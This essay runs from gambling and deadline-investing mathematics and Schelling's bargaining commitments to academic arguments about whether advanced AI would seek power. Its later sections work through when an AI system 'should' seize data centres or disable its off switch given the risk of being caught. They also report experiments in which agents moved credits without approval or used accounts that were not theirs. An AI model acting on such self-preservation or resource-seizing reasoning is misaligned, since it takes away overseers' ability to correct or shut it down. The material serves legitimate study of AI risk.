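Each further unit therefore raises her chance by q/p times as much as the unit before it. Adding up these increases, with f(0) = 0 and f(100) = 1, gives the formula that appears in Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after Dubins and Savage's book:

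f(x) = [(q/p)ˣ − 1] / [(q/p)¹⁰⁰ − 1]

When p is 0.45, q/p is about 1.22. The top of the fraction is then about 150 and the bottom about 519 million, so her chance is roughly 3 in 10 million. When p is 0.55, q/p is about 0.82 and her chance is 0.993. The table adds two ways of betting in between.

| How she bets | Wins 45% of bets | Wins 50% | Wins 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 0.2025 | 0.25 | 0.3025 |
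| 25 units each time | 0.180 | 0.25 | 0.329 |
| 5 units each time | 0.032 | 0.25 | 0.645 |
| 1 unit each time (timid play) | 0.0000003 | 0.25 | 0.993 |

The odds matter so much because they decide whether betting more money in total helps or hurts. A gambler who wins 45% of her bets loses, on average, a tenth of whatever she stakes. She ends with 100 units or nothing, so her average final sum is 100 times her chance of success, and that chance must be

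(25 − 0.1 × average total staked) / 100

When the gambler wins 45% of her bets, she loses on average a tenth of what she stakes. In bold play she stakes 25 units, and then 50 more if she wins the first bet. This averages 47.5 units and gives her a 0.2025 chance of reaching her goal. In timid play she stakes about 250 units on average before she is ruined, and a tenth of that is all the money she had. When she wins 55% of her bets, she gains on average a tenth of what she stakes. Bold play then stakes 52.5 units on average and gives her a 0.3025 chance, while timid play stakes about 743 and gives her a 0.993 chance.

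In an unfavourable game, making many bets lets the timid gambler recover from losses but also ruins her. She looks far more robust at the start because she can lose 24 bets in a row and still be playing, while the bold gambler has a 55% chance of being out after one.

Dubins and Savage proved that no policy beats bold play when the odds are even or worse. When the odds are even or better and the smallest bet is one unit, no policy beats timid play. If the odds are favourable and the gambler can make smaller bets, her chance of reaching the goal approaches certainty as the bets shrink. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, betting half a unit instead of one reduces her risk of failure from about one in 150 to one in 23,000, but increases the average number of bets from 743 to about 1,500.

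Bold play is optimal at bad odds, but other policies can do equally well. A gambler with 30 units can stake 20 of them instead of all 30, leaving her with 50 if she wins and 10 if she loses. If she plays boldly from then on, her chance of reaching 100 is the same as if she had staked everything. So she can sometimes keep a reserve without changing her chance of success.

A limit on stakes can make the boldest permitted bet a mistake. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains why with a case like this one. The gambler has 49 units, needs 100, and may stake at most 30. If she stakes 30 and loses, she has 19, and three straight wins take her only to 38, 68 and 98. If she stakes 29 and loses, she has 20, and three straight wins take her to 40, 70 and 100. When wins are rare enough, this extra way to reach 100 makes the smaller stake better. Dubins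 also showed that bold play can fail if the chance of winning a bet depends on how much money the gambler has, even when that chance is always below one half. The general lesson about unfavourable odds still holds, but "stake as much as you can" is reliable only in simple games.

A gambler often doesn't know the odds. Suppose she knows that she wins either 45% or 55% of her bets, but not which. If she must stick to one way of betting, timid play gives her the better chance of reaching her goal as long as she thinks there is at least a 23% chance that the odds are favourable. The threshold is this low because choosing bold play when the odds are favourable lowers her chance of success by 69 percentage points, while choosing timid play when they are unfavourable lowers it by only about 20. She can do better by starting with small bets and switching to bold play with what remains if she loses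 too often.

### Reaching a sum by a deadline

A driver has 40 minutes to reach the airport. The main road always takes 50 minutes, and a mountain road takes 30 but is open only one day in five. She should try the mountain road, because the main road is certain to make her late. If she had an hour, the main road would be the better choice.

A deadline can have the same effect on a gambler who wins 55% of her bets. If she bets one unit at a time, she needs 75 more wins than losses to get from 25 to 100, so timid play can't succeed with only 74 bets left. With only two or three left, no policy gives her a better chance than bold play's 0.3025, even though each bet is in her favour.

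Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, solved the corresponding problem for an investor who can change her holdings at any moment. He found the policy that gives her the best chance of having a given sum on a given date. When her only choices are a safe account and one stock with constant expected return and volatility, the policy is equivalent to buying a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the stock is above a certain price on that date and nothing otherwise. With several stocks, the bet is on the mixture of them with the highest long-run growth.

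Her best chance of success is

P = Φ( Φ⁻¹(w e^(rT) / g) + (m − r)√T / σ )

where w is the money she has, g the sum she needs, T the number of years, r the safe interest rate, and m and σ the stock's expected return and volatility. Φ is again the standard normal probability, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

Suppose a saver has $50,000 and needs $100,000 in five years. A safe account pays 2%, and a diversified fund has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 16%. The account would give her about $55,300. If she put everything in the fund and left it there, she would have a 16% chance of doubling her money. Browne's policy raises that chance to Φ(0.13 + 0.84), or 83%. It amounts to a bet that pays exactly $100,000 if the fund ends the five years no more than about 1% below today's price, and nothing otherwise.

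She can produce the same result by trading, without finding anyone who sells this contract. She starts by borrowing $50,000 and holding $100,000 of the fund. If she falls behind, she increases her borrowing relative to what she has left. If she gets far enough ahead for interest alone to reach the target, she moves everything into the safe account.

The policy for a single stock doesn't depend on the stock's expected return, as long as that return is higher than the safe rate. A saver who expects 5% should hold the same amounts as one who expects 8%, although the chance of success is 71% if 5% is right and 83% if 8% is right. This helps because investors found expected returns the hardest numbers to estimate.

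The 83% is an upper limit that no real saver could reach. With one trading day left and the fund right at the critical price, she would have about $50,000 and would need to hold almost $4 million of the fund. Nobody would lend her that much, and a sudden fall overnight would leave her in debt. Still, much of the gap between 16% and 83% comes from giving up results she has no use for. If she simply holds the fund, she may finish with $90,000, which misses her goal, or $150,000, which is $50,000 more than she needs. Under Browne's policy, she gives up both kinds of result in exchange for finishing with exactly enough more often.

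An agent that values only success should accept this exchange, because it counts ending with $99,000 and ending with nothing as equal failures. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) notes that goal-based strategies are concerned more with the risk of falling short by a date than with volatility. But few people saving for retirement would regard $99,000 and nothing as equally bad. If the saver values ending with nothing at zero, and a guaranteed $55,300 at more than 83% of the value of $100,000, she should leave her money in the account.

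Whether the gambler should bet also depends on how much a near miss is worth to her. If she values every unit equally, she shouldn't bet at all when she wins only 45% of the time, because each bet reduces the amount she can expect to have. Bold play makes sense at those odds only because 99 units are no more use to her than none. For the same reason, a single stock was the better way to multiply money by twenty.

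### Giving up options where an opponent can see it

People, unlike dice and share prices, respond to what a gambler can do next. The economist Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain by making some of his own options worse.

In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house, so she can hold out for $19,000. The buyer then bets a third person $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The bet is enforceable, and he shows it to the seller. If we add that the house is worth $15,000 to the seller, the gains are as follows.

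| Result | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Sale at $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 | $4,000 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bet doesn't improve any result for the buyer, and it makes one much worse. He would otherwise agree to pay $19,000, because a gain of $1,000 is better than nothing. With the bet in place, he would refuse, and the seller can see this. She must now choose between gaining $1,000 and gaining nothing, so she sells at $16,000.

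The bet works only if the seller sees and understands it before she settles her own position. Otherwise, in Schelling's words, it is "a needless surrender of flexibility". It must also be hard to undo. The seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third person with nothing. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people at once.

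The other danger is that both sides commit themselves. If the seller has already bound herself to accept no less than $19,000, the buyer's bet prevents a sale. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each able to sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. If the buyer would otherwise pay $19,000, the bet is worth making only if he thinks there is less than a 75% chance that the seller is already bound, since he gives up a certain gain of $1,000 for a chance of $4,000.

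A buyer whose only goal is to own the house shouldn't make the bet, because he might lose a house he could have bought for $19,000. But suppose he has $20,000 and also needs a new $4,000 roof before he can live there. If he pays $19,000 for the house, he can't afford the roof. The bet then turns certain failure into success, unless the seller has bound herself first. So a commitment can raise the value of a position, but only when the goal requires the opponent's concession.

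Schelling's other examples come from politics and labour disputes. Union leaders who want $2 an hour, and expect an offer of $1.60, may persuade their members that anything much below $2 would be a failure. The management then knows that the leaders can't accept less without losing their positions. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls seeing such tactics continually during five years of work on foreign aid and military negotiations. That is one participant's impression, and he concedes in the earlier essay that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate commitment from an accidental one.

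The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), which explains why they won the Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his troops to convince the enemy that they won't retreat. It also describes how a partial commitment can be enough. Suppose two countries dispute some territory, and one of them values seizing it unopposed at 10, a negotiated division at 6 and a war at 0 (the numbers are illustrative). If its rival is committed to a probability z of responding with force, seizing the territory is worth 10(1 − z). This is less than 6 when z is above 0.4, so the rival can deter the seizure without making war certain to follow it. This is also safer than threatening certain war, because the first country might attack anyway or respond to a false alarm.

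Giving up options doesn't help against nature. The value of a position depends on the best available action, and the probability of what follows each action doesn't depend on what else the agent could have done. Removing an action therefore can't raise that value. An explorer who burns her boat, for example, doesn't make the river easier to cross. When the agent faces an opponent, however, those probabilities include the opponent's choices, which can change when the opponent sees that she has fewer options.

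A commitment works only if the opponent both sees it and wants to avoid the outcome it threatens. The seller gives way because she too would lose if there were no sale. In chess, no result is one that both players want to avoid, so a player can't frighten her opponent by throwing away her own rook. Likewise, a general who burns the bridges behind him loses his line of retreat and gains nothing if the enemy would fight to the end regardless.

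Schelling's point can sometimes apply to a person's dealings with herself. A traveller who knows that she tends to spend her taxi money in the station bar may be more likely to reach the airport if she gives it to a friend who will be on the same bus. This doesn't contradict the argument about nature, which assumes that she will use her options well.

### What it costs to keep options open

Keeping an option open usually takes money, time or attention. If a reserve raises the chance of success by six percentage points, but the time spent on it lowers that chance by one point every month, it is worth keeping for less than six months. Better information about when trouble will come may justify a smaller reserve, as it did for Epstein's saver. People easily overlook what they give up to keep an option open, because they give it up in small amounts and may never see the benefit.

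Lost specialisation is harder to notice. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, describe a student who can't decide between computer programming and poetry, so he takes classes in both. He becomes proficient in both but expert in neither. Suppose he has time for twelve courses, and employers in either field want eight. He can take four outside his main subject and still qualify. If he divides his time equally, he finishes with six in each and qualifies for neither career, although both seemed open until near the end.

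He could have avoided this by setting a deadline for choosing. After four courses in each subject, he has four left to take, exactly enough to finish one subject. If he takes one more course in each, he can no longer finish either. Being able to choose later is useful only if the person eventually chooses, and a student who keeps waiting for slightly better information can lose every career option without rejecting any of them.

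### Experiments with disappearing doors

Shin and Ariely tested whether people pay too much to keep options available. Participants had 100 clicks in a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room paid a random amount, averaging 3 cents in every room, and a click on another door moved them to that room but paid nothing. For half of the 157 participants in the first experiment, the doors always stayed open. For the others, each click shrank the doors of the two rooms they weren't in by a fifteenth of their original width. A door disappeared for good after 15 clicks without a visit, but one click on it before then restored it to full size.

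When doors could disappear, participants switched rooms 16.7 times on average and earned 14% less than they would have by staying in one room throughout. When doors couldn't disappear, they switched 7.5 times and earned 8% less. The extra switching could still have been sensible, because nobody had told them that the rooms paid the same on average, and someone still comparing rooms has a reason to keep them available.

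In the second experiment, some participants practised first, and others learned in advance that the three rooms paid the same on average. Neither significantly reduced the effect of disappearing doors. Participants stopped visiting one of the rooms for good after about 10 clicks when doors stayed open, but only after about 27 when doors could disappear. In the third experiment, some participants paid 3 cents for each switch as well as losing a click, and the threat of disappearing doors still more than doubled switching overall, from 5.4 times to 13.3. Shin and Ariely say that the fee doubled the cost of switching, but they also list an average payment of 10 cents a click for this experiment, which would mean the fee added only 30%.

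In the fourth and most informative experiment, participants could bring back a door that had disappeared, and for one group this was free. That group had no more reason to protect a door than people whose doors stayed open, yet they switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 when doors stayed open and 12.8 when doors could disappear for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that a dislike of seeing options vanish matters more than any wish for flexibility. With 91 people in five groups, the experiment can't rule out that a wish for flexibility accounts for some of the difference, but the free group's extra switching is hard to explain that way.

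The sums were tiny. In the first experiment the extra switches cost about 28 cents a person, and people may be more careful with a career. The game also left out most of what makes an option useful, because nothing unexpected could happen to the room a participant was in.

Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, argue that the habit makes sense in some environments. A berry patch gets worse as an animal feeds from it, so the animal will soon need another. A skill or a friendship usually gets better with use, so dividing time among many keeps any one from becoming very good. In their version of the game, 63 German students played slot machines in three casinos. The researchers told them that payments would rise with use in one casino, fall in another and stay the same in the third, but payments actually followed the same pattern in all three.

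In the casino with steady payments, students switched rooms 8.9 times when rooms could close and 5.5 times when they couldn't, which confirms the original result. The threat of closure increased switching most where students expected machines to run down, so people do consider whether they are likely to need an alternative. But the students whose rooms could close were no better at finding the best-paying room, so they used up turns on extra switches without learning anything useful. This habit does most harm in situations like that of a student choosing between programming and poetry, because both skills improve with practice.

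### Odds, time, near misses and opponents

Suppose a theatre company has $25,000 and needs $100,000 by June to buy its building. A small concert costs $5,000 and brings in $5,500 on average, so the company would need about 150 of them to raise the other $75,000. It could instead spend all $25,000 on a gala with a one in five chance of bringing in $100,000.

The gala loses $5,000 on average. If June is several years away, the company should put on concerts, because the odds are slightly in its favour and it has time to benefit from them. If June is ten weeks away, the company can't put on 150 concerts, so the gala raises its chance of reaching the goal from zero to one in five. If the concerts lost money on average, the gala would probably be better even with years left, since each concert would, on average, take the company further from its goal.

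This assumes the company has no other use for its $25,000. If the money would pay for a year's rent on another stage, the company has to weigh a one in five chance of owning its building against the certainty of performing next season. The more it values that season, the better the gala's odds need to be.

The landlord may also respond to what the company can do. Before spending anything, the company's board could publicly adopt a rule against paying more than $40,000. Only a members' meeting in July could change the rule. A landlord with no other buyer and no wish to keep an old theatre might accept $40,000. The company would then need 30 concerts, or three a week until June. But if another buyer is ready to pay $100,000, the rule guarantees that the company will lose the building.

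## Whether a robust position requires control over resources

The theatre company could also try to get its building by forging the deed or threatening the landlord. Most boards would never consider this, because they care about more than the building. Levinstein and Rushing assess an argument that a very capable AI system might have no such scruples, and would take whatever helped it reach its goal.

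### Where the word "power" changes its meaning

The argument they examine has six premises. It is possible to build AI systems that are smarter than humans and have goals. Such systems would pursue their goals extremely effectively. They would be under natural pressure to seek power at our expense, unless specific safeguards stopped them or their goals suited us. By default, neither condition would hold. People will want to build these systems despite the risks. Once the systems exist, they will be extraordinarily hard to stop. The conclusion is that humanity will suffer a catastrophe and, at best, end up much worse off.

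The premise about seeking power usually rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists staying alive, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources among them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. If the thesis is true, we can predict some of what an AI system will do without knowing its final goals.

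Levinstein and Rushing argue that "power" changes meaning within this argument. A capable agent with a distant goal would plausibly seek goal-robust power, since that only means being well placed to reach the goal. But humans lose control of their future only if the agent gains resource-control power. Predictions about an agent with an unknown goal use a third sense, goal-agnostic power. Moving between these senses is like arguing that because a traveller with taxi money has more power than one without, and powerful people can give orders to others, the traveller can give orders to the bus driver.

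The argument could still be repaired. Someone would have to show that an AI system can't be well placed to reach most goals without controlling things that people need.

### Averaging over goals

One attempt to make the argument precise measures how useful a position is across many possible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains a measure called POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021:

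POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and R gives the reward it gets in each state. V*(s) is the most reward it can collect from s onwards, when each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the current reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents, whose γ is close to 1.

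Suppose the agent can move to any of k places and stay there forever, and the rewards in those places are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. POWER is then the average value of the highest of the k rewards, which is k/(k + 1). It is 1/2 with one place and 3/4 with three.

In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left, or shut down for good. The right-hand room has two spots, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit. With random rewards of the same kind, a very patient agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the right-hand room, 7/12 in the left-hand room and 1/2 after shutting down. Going right is best for about 47% of such agents, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%.

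Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a choice that leaves more options open is best for at least as many ways of assigning rewards to states as a choice that leaves fewer. They conjectured that patient agents would therefore tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

POWER averages over goals in an environment whose rules are known. Goal-robust power fixes the goal and varies the environment, and the two can rank positions in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten possible goals, and an agent can choose between two positions that give it these chances of success:

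| Goal | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of goals 1 to 7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Goal 8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Each of goals 9 and 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.34 |

A is much better on average, but an agent that pursues only goal 9 is nine times as likely to succeed from B. An observer who considers all ten goals equally likely should still expect the agent to prefer A. That prediction would be right for seven of the goals and wrong for two, and the agent would be indifferent if it had goal 8. An observer who knows that engineers trained the agent to pursue goal 9 should no longer rely on the average.

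The table also leaves out what happens if the environment changes. Suppose B's 0.9 for goal 9 depends on one supplier and falls to 0.1 if that supplier closes, while a third position gives 0.8 either way. The agent should choose the third position if the supplier has more than a one in eight chance of closing. An average over goals doesn't help with this decision, because the agent already knows its goal and is unsure only about the supplier.

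Chess has the same structure. A player who controls the centre is preparing for different replies from her opponent, rather than for different goals, such as losing on purpose. A measure that averages over goals might rate her position highly, because a player with many legal moves can reach many arrangements of the pieces. But it would be measuring something close to mobility, which Turing warned players not to maximise. One version of POWER for two agents assumes that one agent learns so much faster than the other that the slower agent's behaviour is practically fixed in the meantime. That assumption might suit a superintelligent machine dealing with a human, but not two evenly matched chess players who keep adapting to each other.

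### Measuring the power that people keep

Averaging over goals makes more sense when the aim is to protect people whose goals we don't know. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective for an AI system that would preserve human power without guessing what anyone wants. For each possible goal, the system estimates C, the chance that a person would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate uses a model of how people really behave, so a car adds little to the power of someone who can't drive. Her power, measured in bits, is then

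I = log₂ ΣC²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits. Ignoring delay, a person in position A would have 2.70 bits and a person in position B 1.32. A person with a 74% chance of reaching each of the ten goals would have only 2.45 bits, although her average chance is the same as in A, because squaring the chances favours reliable success. Heitzig and Potham chose this deliberately, since they consider someone who can choose between two certain outcomes more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses.

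A person can also have a great deal of influence and still not get what she wants. If a ticket machine is miswired so that every button prints a ticket to a different destination from the one on its label, passengers who trust the labels still decide which ticket comes out, but none of them gets the right one. Anyone who knew the wiring could work out where they had wanted to go. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that such mix-ups are possible in general. In simulations of random environments, they compared measures of a person's influence, of how much her behaviour reveals about her goal, and of her chance of reaching it. The three measures agreed on the best position only about half the time.

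The same applies to an AI system pursuing a goal of its own. If it took control of whatever gave it the most influence, it could end up worse placed than one that had secured a few things it needed.

### Why a robust plan might not involve seizing resources

Levinstein and Rushing give two reasons to doubt that an AI system seeking goal-robust power would try to control what people need. One is that the most robust plan depends on the goal. They imagine an AI system whose goal is to calculate the digits of π. Turning the universe into computing hardware might be the quickest way, but rival AI systems, alien civilisations or cosmic events could disrupt it. The system might do better to seed the galaxy with tough, engineered organisms that calculate π wherever they land. On this view, an AI system won't seek resource-control power unless it needs that power to reach its particular goal robustly.

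Levinstein and Rushing's other reason is that a system working backwards from its goal will find only conditions that matter to that goal. The π-calculating system needs computers, but it may not need to own silicon mines and chip factories. It may be better off with an economy that can make chips, improve their design and survive environmental damage. They compare the system to a great mathematician who would cross the street for an extra $10 million but might not give up a large part of her life to get rich.

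These examples show that a robust plan needn't involve capturing factories, but not that it would leave humans in charge. A system that filled the galaxy with its organisms would use a lot of matter that people might want for something else. A system that depended on a healthy economy would have a reason to protect it, but might also have a reason to manage the people who run it.

How much a system should take also depends on what it risks by taking it. Suppose an AI system must calculate a trillion digits of π by a deadline, and each data centre it uses has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing. One data centre gives it a 90% chance of success, two give it 99% and three give it 99.9%. If it can rent more, it should. But suppose it can get more only by seizing them, and each seizure carries a 1% chance that people notice and shut the system down for good. Seizing a second data centre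 would raise its chance of success from 90% to 98%, but seizing a third would lower it slightly, so the system should stop at two.

If seizing each data centre carries only a one in a million chance of discovery, the system should continue until it has six. A system that values nothing but its goal stops only when taking more would make failure more likely, and that happens much later if people can hardly stop it. If its goal were to calculate as many digits as possible, more data centres would always be useful.

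Levinstein and Rushing conclude that we should be agnostic about whether an AI system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence until we know its goal and how it could reach that goal robustly. They nevertheless personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system will do so, which is plenty of reason to worry. They didn't calculate this figure, and the number of plausible ways to catastrophe may have influenced it as much as their analysis of power did.

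### When the trouble comes from other agents

Extra data centres don't help if they all stop for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system's owners will switch it off before the deadline. Its chance of success can't exceed 95%, however many data centres it has. Once it has two, their failure adds only about a 1% risk, so the owners are the biggest threat to its plan. Any agent able to judge how fragile its plans are would notice this.

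There is good reason to think that robustness can lead to control over people. Other agents are hard to predict, can interfere with many routes at once and, unlike the weather, may respond to the system's precautions. Survival also helps with almost any goal. Levinstein and Rushing agree that an AI system would probably want to survive, or at least to leave a successor with the same goals, until it had achieved them. They also accept that it might take aggressive measures if it saw humans, or another AI system humans might build, as a genuine threat. It could need large quantities of a raw material that we need too, or kill us as a side effect of something else, as people kill animals when they develop land.

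But taking control carries its own danger, and there are other ways to reduce the danger from other people. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of being left alone if it does nothing, and its owners would certainly shut it down if it tried to disable its off switch and failed. Trying would improve its chance of survival if the attempt had a 99% chance of working, but not if it had a 90% chance. Instead of taking control, the system might finish its task early, or be so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off. Levinstein and Rushing add that a system with no physical presence might want people around to trade with.

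Whether one agent's power reduces another's depends on what they want. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they would all give way if anyone suggested something else. Each could get any topping, so each has complete power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and none would give way, they couldn't all have that power. An AI system thus has more reason to disempower people when they want something incompatible with its goal and can insist on it.

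Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every competitor, in part because they may care at least a little about people in other states. This comparison is reassuring about an AI system only if the system also cares about something besides its main goal. Thorstad makes a similar point about people. More money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Assuming a single fixed goal helps define goal-robust power, but an agent that actually had only one goal would be unusually dangerous.

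### What the convergence thesis leaves unproved

Thorstad separates three claims that are often conflated in discussions of instrumental convergence. The first is that power would help agents reach many different goals. The second is that many agents will pursue it. The third is that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently and catastrophically loses control. The argument about AI depends on the third claim, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't establish it.

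Thorstad makes three criticisms of Turner and colleagues' theorems. The first is that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and much more argument is needed to show that an agent that does these things would disempower humanity. An agent might, for example, avoid shutdown in order to save the whales.

In the second, designers give the agent an imaginary "Dreamland" in place of a single shutdown state. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move between forever but never leave. In the example with two rooms, if Dreamland had nine such states, about 74% of the patient agents with random rewards would do best to go there. If real agents would behave like this, the danger is easy to remove. But if they would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of states is not a good guide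 to their behaviour. The robustness ratio has the same weakness, as the example of the hospital official who merged six arrangements into two showed.

The third criticism is that we can't learn what an agent is like by shuffling its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most ways of shuffling these values would favour a crime, but that doesn't make Thorstad likely to commit one. Similarly, training doesn't set an AI system's goals by shuffling them at random.

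This is a persuasive argument against treating a trained system's goals as random, but it leaves open which goals training produces. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to minimise the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad argues that language models understand instructions far better than such simple systems. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But that is weak evidence of how a model would act, because a model can answer a question correctly and still act differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

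### Which choices random goals favour

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks which choices the agent would then tend to make. Gallow finds three biases, none of which is simply a bias towards power.

The agent would be somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome might be very good or very bad by the agent's standards, while an act with many possible outcomes tends to be about average, so the best available act is more likely to be a predictable one. Eliminating humanity might make the future more predictable, but the result of the attempt would depend on how people responded, so this bias doesn't clearly favour trying.

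In many situations, the agent would also be more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, since its future self will probably serve those desires better if it still has them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes even this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent can take a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If it knows all the prizes in advance and each is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

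A bias towards having more choices isn't always a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise gives it the same choice again. If it can play up to nine times, there are ten plans, and nine of them begin by playing. An agent equally likely to prefer each plan would therefore probably play, although the longest plan gives it only a 19% chance of surviving. The game is unusual, though, because in most situations an agent that risks its life gains few choices and may lose them all.

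One of Gallow's results is that, for any two complete plans with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either. A reader of Gallow's draft objected that nearly all the best plans could still begin with the same step. Suppose an agent has 100 moves to turn a dial from 0 to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. Each move turns the dial by up to one unit, but the agent can use its first move to install a motor that lets it turn the dial by up to ten. The motor raises the share of possible targets the agent can reach from 10% to 99%, so the agent should nearly always start by installing it.

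Gallow had already replied to an earlier version of the objection by saying that two biases compete. An early step towards greater power may lead to more plans, but those plans may be less predictable, and Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger. In the dial example, where nothing is left to chance, the balance clearly favours installing the motor. So technology can be useful for nearly every goal in some environments, but whether it is in ours depends on facts that neither side can establish by reasoning about random desires.

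### Absolute power and positions that cannot be ranked

Tarsney accepts more of the convergence thesis than Gallow does. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second would, and more. Survival roughly meets this condition, because a living agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information also meets it, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

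Few real choices are like this, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, so that the chosen outcome has a probability of 1/4.

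| What the agent wants | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one particular outcome | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| To get one particular outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easily pleased agent should choose to rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please should choose the power to favour the outcome it wants. If an observer has no idea which kind of agent this is, they can't say which position the agent would consider more powerful.

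The difficulty disappears if one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Whatever the goal, no position is better for reaching it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. An agent with a 30% chance of reaching its goal should accept a gamble with a 40% chance of absolute power, even if losing means certain failure, but an agent with a 90% chance should refuse it. A system that is well placed to reach its goal without taking control thus has less to gain from trying to take it, although it should still try if it is nearly certain to succeed.

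Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility and allows that some may intrinsically dislike seeking power. He also thinks we may learn little from convergence about AI systems in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power and seeking power is usually very risky. So the predictions depend heavily on how much stronger the most capable system is than everyone who might oppose it.

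### What AI agents have done in experiments

Two studies from 2026 gave AI agents ordinary computer work and recorded whether they took more than they were allowed or needed. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short. The agent could scale services down or request an extension, but it could also move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a job through an account that wasn't its own and had a higher quota. Other shortcuts involved hidden notes or tampering with shutdown controls. Each model did eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

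The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The versions of the tasks made a large difference:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

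Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. They mostly took shortcuts when they had no other way to finish or when the rules allowed it, which fits Levinstein and Rushing's view that an agent will take what its plan requires. In one run, when the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved exactly that amount from another team. GPT-5.5, in the same situation, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

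Even with the official route blocked, the agents took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of the blocked tasks with the Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving the models an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18, and reminding them of the policy worked equally well.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked more directly for agents that went beyond what their task needed. Seven models each administered a Linux computer through ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns per task. Each model repeated this ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. A language model judge checked for behaviour such as hoarding resources, creating back doors or resisting shutdown. It flagged 51 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers agreed with 40 of these. The average score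 for acquiring resources was 0.87%. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge flagged every run, so it could at least recognise obvious cases.

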